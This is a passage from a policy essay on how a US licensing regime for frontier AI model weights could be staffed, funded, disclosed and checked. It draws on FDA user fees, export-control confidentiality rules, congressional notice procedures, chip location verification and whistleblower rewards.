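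Such protections already exist for other kinds of licensing. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must quickly either grant a license or go to court and prove that the film is not protected by the First Amendment. Export licensing, by contrast, involves long reviews and is exempt from ordinary court review. A law that applied the *Freedman* rules to open-weight releases would probably survive a legal challenge more easily and would also limit political delay.

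The speech argument is strongest when a developer wants to publish weights for everyone. It is much weaker for the five private copies in the example, which look like ordinary product deliveries to customers. A licensing requirement for private transfers could therefore be on firmer legal ground than one for publication, even though publication spreads the weights much further.

### Alternatives to individual licenses

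Congress could set fixed technical limits, such as a ban on exporting the weights of any model that passes a defined hacking test. A company would have no official to lobby about its own case, and everyone would know the rule in advance. But companies would design their models around the test if they could, and the Japanese telecom company would be treated the same as a much riskier buyer.

Registration is less burdensome than licensing, but it doesn't block any activity. The FRONTIER Act would create a public registry of large developers, and China already requires companies to register exports of weights. Officials can use a registry to see what exists and whom to question, which would fill a large gap in the Risk Evaluation Act.

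Liability would let developers decide for themselves and pay for the harm they cause, but it works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose a company worth $2 billion has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $20 million. It has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers were willing to sell it. Victims would also have to prove which model an attacker used. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes a duty on companies to design safe products. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable steps, so officials wouldn't have to wait for a disaster.

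A government could also license the firm instead of each model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argued for regulating the largest developers as companies, partly because triggers based on individual models go out of date. Officials would review each developer's security, staff and testing once a year, and routine releases would not need approval. That would mean perhaps ten reviews a year, far fewer than if every release or customer needed permission. The program for Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants shows that once a company has standing approval, its activities can become more sensitive without anyone having to approve the change. A licensed firm should therefore still need separate permission for a few irreversible acts, such as sending dangerous weights abroad.

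Some advocates want binding rules but not necessarily licenses. In a letter to Senate leaders published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asks for enforceable government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has proposed a "kill switch" law under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a model shut down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order would work for a model on the developer's own servers but not for a stolen copy.

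Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) put less weight on controlling models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they accept that AI will keep improving quickly, but expect human and organizational change to set the pace of its effects. They call societal resilience the most neglected defense. For hacking, resilience would mean fixing software faster and being able to restore systems after an attack. These measures protect against models from every source, including those that American licensing could not cover. Resilience is less reassuring for biological weapons, because human vulnerability to disease cannot be fixed the way software can.

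Resilience also complicates the decision about the five partners. The telecom company wants to use the model to fix flaws in its network, which a thief then couldn't exploit. Denying it any access would therefore also harm security. Supervised network access would preserve most of the benefit for partners that can legally use it, but those that can't send their code abroad would still need a copy or have to rely on a weaker model.

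## The staff, disclosure and checks a model license would need

The officials deciding on the five requests for model weights would have to test the model's hacking ability and inspect a data center in the Gulf. They might also have to refuse a buyer with business ties to the president's family, and they would need protection from being fired for it. BIS's experience suggests that a licensing law would need to provide for all of this explicitly.

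### How many reviewers?

Suppose a licensor receives 40 applications a year and takes 30 days to review each. By Little's law, it has 40 × 30 / 365, or about 3.3, under review on average. If each review needs a team of ten, the licensor needs about 33 specialists. A team might include people who test for hacking and biological risks, engineers who can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and someone who knows how to secure a data center.

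| Applications a year | Days of work on each | Under review at once | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 3.3 | 33 |
| 40 | 90 | 9.9 | 99 |
| 400 | 30 | 32.9 | 329 |
| 400 | 90 | 98.6 | 986 |

A longer review needs more staff only if reviewers spend the extra time working on it. An application that spends 60 of its 90 days waiting for a signature needs no more reviewers than one that takes 30 days. The number of applications depends mainly on what the law covers. Forty applications might be enough to cover frontier releases and a few transfers of weights, but reviewing 10,000 individual users this way would take more than 8,000 specialists. An access license would therefore have to cover whole classes of users.

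Thirty-three is also too few in practice. Reviewers can't use idle time to test models that haven't arrived, so an agency staffed for exactly the average would fall steadily behind. If applications arrive at random, more than three will be open at once about 42% of the time. Six teams, or 60 specialists, would be enough about 95% of the time. Even that may be optimistic, because rival developers sometimes release models within days of each other.

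This is far more staff per application than at BIS, whose licensing arm had 218 positions for nearly 38,000 applications. But a model's dangerous abilities may take weeks to find, while BIS can read a chip's computing power off a data sheet.

AI companies can pay experienced researchers several times a normal federal salary. At an assumed full cost of $400,000 each, 60 specialists would cost $24 million a year. Congress would have to exempt them from the usual pay scale, and even then their best job offers would come from the companies they review. Barring staff from joining an applicant for a year after they leave would make those offers less tempting, but it would also make recruitment harder. The government could pay former staff during that year, at an added cost of up to $4 million a year if ten left annually.

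The reviewers would also need early access to each model and enough computing power to test it. Testing one model on 1,000 H100s for 30 days would cost about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. Testing 40 applicants' models would cost about $58 million, more than twice the cost of the staff. Testing on the developer's machines avoids making another copy of the weights, but the developer may be able to watch the tests and learn what officials look for. Testing at a government site avoids that problem but gives thieves a second place to steal the model from.

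### Should applicants pay?

Staff and computing in this example cost about $82 million a year, more than five times CAISI's reported operating budget. Applicants could cover this with fees of about $2 million each. That is 1.5% of the cost of a $140 million training run but 15% of a $14 million one, so a flat fee would burden small developers most. Congress would need to pass a new law to allow any fee, because the export-control statute forbids application fees.

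The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies fees since 1992, when Congress was worried about slow approvals. The fees paid for more reviewers, and the FDA accepted performance goals in return. *Speed, Safety, and Industry Funding* (Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2017) reports that by 2017 companies were paying 75% of the cost of scientific review, and that the fees had made approvals faster.

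Patients seem to have benefited overall. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, an economic study, estimates that faster access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years and caused the loss of at most about 56,000. But the estimate of losses counts only drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, so it misses harm from drugs that stayed on the market. Wolfe (2014), in *Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA's drug approval*, discusses evidence that withdrawals and "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on a drug label, became more common after the fee system began. Other counts of withdrawals show no change.

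These results may not carry over to AI. A sick patient can gain years of life from an early approval, while the gain from releasing a model two months sooner is mostly commercial. The FDA can also get a bad drug off the market, which nobody can do with published weights.

Drug fees have also given companies influence over the FDA's priorities. The agency negotiates the fees and its own goals with the industry, then sets out the goals in a "commitment letter", according to *FDA Depends on Industry Funding; Money Comes with Strings Attached*, by the watchdog group POGO. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard scholar of the FDA, told POGO that the system is "unique in the degree to which industry sets the terms of the agenda". The fee law expires periodically, so the FDA needs a new deal to keep its staff. A National Academies report cites a proposal to remove the expiry date for this reason, as well as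 the opposing argument that companies are paying for a valuable service, a timely decision.

It isn't clear how much the fees sped up reviews. Cato Institute's *How Have User Fees Affected FDA* found little evidence that changes in the FDA's budget had affected review times before the fees began. If money had little effect, the new goals and political pressure may explain much of the speedup, and a model licensor that copied the system would face that pressure as well as receive the money.

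Capture through fees would be a bigger danger in AI because so few companies would pay them. If one developer supplied a third of the budget, officials would give its complaints extra weight. An annual levy on all large developers, in proportion to revenue, would be safer than a fee per application because each company would owe it whether or not it applied. Congress would set the agency's goals without negotiating them with the industry.

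### Section 1761(h)

If Congress based model licensing on the existing export statute, nearly all the files would be secret. Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act keeps license files, classification requests and evidence from investigations confidential unless the commerce secretary decides otherwise. The public can't obtain them through a freedom-of-information request.

Congress and GAO can still see the files. Under the U.S. Code, either the chairman or the senior minority member of a relevant committee can request them. Members can publish confidential material only if the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee used this process to release the Huawei and SMIC figures in 2021 and the AI chip records in 2026.

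Getting the files from BIS took much longer than voting to release them. In January 2023 the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) listed six unmet or partly met requests, the oldest from November 2020. Commerce had not responded to two of them. It had answered a March 2022 request for monthly data on SMIC licenses almost nine months later, with a two-page letter that contained no data. The section sets no deadline for answering Congress, so a model-licensing law should either add one or require the agency to send the files automatically.

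### Ten approvals out of ten

When there are few applicants, outsiders can learn very little from the approval rate, which is the figure they tend to ask for first. If officials refuse a share p of applications on average, the chance that they approve ten in a row is (1 − p)^10, or about 5% when p is 26%. Ten approvals out of ten are therefore compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true refusal rate anywhere from zero to about 26%. After 40 approvals with no refusals, a whole year in the staffing example, the upper limit is still about 7%.

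Favoritism is harder still to detect. Suppose two developers file five applications each, and officials refuse two of the ten. If the refusals fell at random, both would go to the same developer 44% of the time, so that pattern alone is weak evidence of favoritism. This calculation treats all ten applications as equally risky, which they wouldn't be. To judge whether officials were fair, outsiders need to know the reasons for each decision.

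### What to publish

With 40 decisions a year, officials can explain every one. A short public summary could name the applicant, the main risk and the reason for the decision. At 40 hours per summary, writing them would take about one full-time employee. Officials should also summarize withdrawn and returned applications. Otherwise, companies will withdraw before a refusal and the public record will contain only approvals.

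Officials could publish the kind of limit a license imposes, such as a cap of two outside copies, and keep the details of a site's security secret. They could also publish how each agency voted and a summary of any dissent. Naming agencies instead of individuals would protect reviewers, though an agency that expects publicity may object to a license only to avoid blame.

A log of contacts with applicants would probably be the most useful disclosure for detecting capture. It would have to cover lobbyists' contacts and calls to the White House, because some of the most important conversations about Nvidia's chips involved officials well above the licensing staff. The log would be easy to keep, but presidents may claim that their conversations are privileged. It also shouldn't discourage ordinary questions. CSIS recommends automatic status updates, which would spare small companies from hiring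 a well-connected law firm to find out where their applications stand. It also suggests a dashboard or quarterly report on processing times, which an oversight body could check without seeing anything confidential.

Developers will object that publication exposes trade secrets, and security officials will object that it helps adversaries. Both objections are serious. If officials explained a refusal by saying that a model could break into a common type of router, they would show thieves which company to target. METR's assessment of Anthropic also shows that a developer may consider much of the best evidence sensitive.

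Delaying publication works well for trade secrets, because training methods are worth much less to a competitor after two years, but instructions for making a pathogen should stay classified. Neither objection justifies hiding a lobbying meeting or an agency's vote for more than a few weeks. An official outside the licensing office should decide what to redact, since applicants would otherwise label embarrassing information a trade secret.

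### Notice to Congress

Congress can also review a decision before it takes effect. Since 1976, the government has had to notify Congress of major arms sales, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would apply the same process to advanced AI chips. Commerce would send Congress each proposed license, and Congress would have 30 days to block it by joint resolution, according to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill.

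Lawfare reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the act 42–2 in January 2026, despite criticism from the White House's AI adviser. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version in April. On December 3, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding it to the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. The version under negotiation would also ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congressional leaders had not released the final text by December 4.

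Congress would rarely manage to block a license. The president's own administration would normally propose the license, so he would probably veto a joint resolution against it, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. In 2019 President Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override any of them.

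Notice would still give members a month to ask questions before the goods leave. For Nvidia's H200s, the public saw the records about six months after the approvals. For models, notice would best suit transfers of weights, because nobody can reverse them and the foreign partner can usually wait. A 30-day pause before every public release would burden developers more, although it could run alongside the agency's own review.

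If officials had to notify Congress only of licenses they wanted to grant, Congress also wouldn't learn about applications they were delaying or restrictions they had failed to impose. A law should therefore require notice of any case that passes its deadline.

### Votes, overrides and deadlines

Suppose each of five agencies has a 60% chance of spotting a hidden danger in a model and a 10% chance of objecting to a safe one. If they judge independently, the voting rule makes a large difference:

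| Rule | Dangerous model stopped | Safe model stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One agency decides | 60% | 10% |
| Majority of five | 68% | 1% |
| Any agency can veto | 99% | 41% |

A majority vote does better on both counts than a single decision, but it still lets through about a third of the dangerous models. Giving every agency a veto stops almost all of them but makes the system nearly unusable. A reasonable compromise would let any agency demand further testing before a majority vote settles the case. In practice the gains would be smaller, because the agencies would share tests, make some of the same mistakes and work for the same president.

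Someone will need the power to overrule a vote, if only because the president has to weigh diplomacy as well as risk. The official who does so should sign a record of which agencies objected, the reason for the override, and any new facts since the vote. Congress and the department's inspector general should get a copy within a week. This would take an hour of a senior official's time and cause some embarrassment, which might prevent the least justified overrides.

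Agencies should file their positions before political appointees join the discussion. Otherwise an appointee can talk an agency out of objecting, and the record will show no override. The same rule should apply to changes to agreed license conditions, because GAO found that BIS had removed some conditions without telling the other departments.

Deadlines don't work unless missing them has consequences. BIS has a legal limit of 90 days, not counting pauses, yet companies in the CSIS survey with China as a main market reported a median review of 210 days. The other companies, of which there were only seven, reported 135. Late applications could go to an independent panel, with the agency required to explain the delay. Approving them automatically would be reckless for dangerous models, and refusing them automatically would let officials reject an application by ignoring it.

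The same panel could hear appeals, and it should accept them from agencies that lost a vote as well as from applicants who were refused. It would need technical members with security clearances. If one case in ten were appealed, the panel would hear about four appeals a year, so part-time members would be enough.

The law should also schedule revisions of its technical thresholds. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold has to fall by a factor of about 2.4 every six months to keep covering the same models. If it improves threefold, the factor is about 1.7. The threshold could fall automatically unless officials published a reason to leave it alone, so whoever wanted a weaker rule would have to justify it. Fixed dates would give both lobbyists and everyone else time to prepare. Each cut would bring in more applications, so Congress would have to revisit staffing at the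 same time.

### Checks after approval

Approved foreign sites need unannounced inspections. Inspectors could check who had access to a model's weights and whether the logs matched the network traffic. If ten outside partners held copies of the weights, visiting each four times a year would cost $2 million annually, assuming each visit costs $50,000.

Security standards matter more because they apply before a theft. One useful measure limits how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A site that produces a billion tokens of text a day sends out about 4 gigabytes, at four bytes per token. If that were the daily limit, a thief who used all of it would need about 500 days to remove a two-terabyte model. Compression would shorten this, and the limit wouldn't stop an employee with a portable drive, so the site would need physical searches too. For a legitimate partner, the limit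 would mostly be an inconvenience, because the partner would have to ask for a higher one whenever its business grew.

Officials can check a chip's location remotely by having a trusted server send it a signal and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds must have come from within 300 kilometers. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds to reply to a Singapore server. The chip also needs a secret key, or another machine near the server could reply in its place. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because ordinary network traffic also causes delays.

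This would have made the Supermicro replicas much less useful, since an empty box can't respond. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that the method has worked in demonstrations on Nvidia's H100s. The Semiconductor Industry Association called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to reporters' questions about it. On November 30 the company said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its own monitoring software, which weakens the claim of infeasibility.

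The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require some form of verification for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on March 26, a week after the Supermicro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The bill is part of the same defense-bill package as the AI OVERWATCH Act.

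The act may not lead to any tracking, though it is known as a tracking bill. The committee's version lets Commerce choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" audits, and gives it up to a year to act. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that a company expecting an audit can move incriminating equipment first. A July 2025 draft also allowed certifications by American companies that keep control of their chips, according to the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). After the Supermicro case, relying mainly on audits and company promises would be odd.

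The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would make chips easier to attack. Any extra software with a network connection carries some risk, but a function that only answers a timing signal is much less dangerous than a remote off switch. False alarms may be the larger problem. If 1% of 100,000 chips went offline each month for repairs or network faults, officials would have 1,000 cases to follow up each month.

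The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that location checks would also help exporters by letting BIS approve more sales without enabling more smuggling. That seems right for sales to countries such as Malaysia. Location checks don't help with rented chips, because a forbidden customer in Shanghai can remotely use a chip that is where it should be. They also can't find stolen weights running on someone else's hardware.

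### Paying informants

Large-scale smuggling takes many people, and any of them could report it. Sun allegedly expected to need about 100 people to set up the replica servers. If each independently had a 1% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. At 3% each, it would be 95%.

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay people who report export violations to BIS and protect them from retaliation. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), and it then went to the House. If the government paid informants 10% of the fines it collected, someone who exposed a case the size of Applied Materials' would receive about $25 million. Rewards paid from fines would cost taxpayers little, but BIS would need investigators to sort through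 the bad tips.

Rewards could encourage employees to report a colleague's unauthorized copy of model weights or a partner's poor security, ideally before anyone steals the weights. The reward would then have to come from a separate fund, since there might be no fine to share. Licensing staff need protection more than rewards. A program that covers only reports of companies' export violations might not protect a reviewer who reports that a political appointee ordered an unsafe approval.
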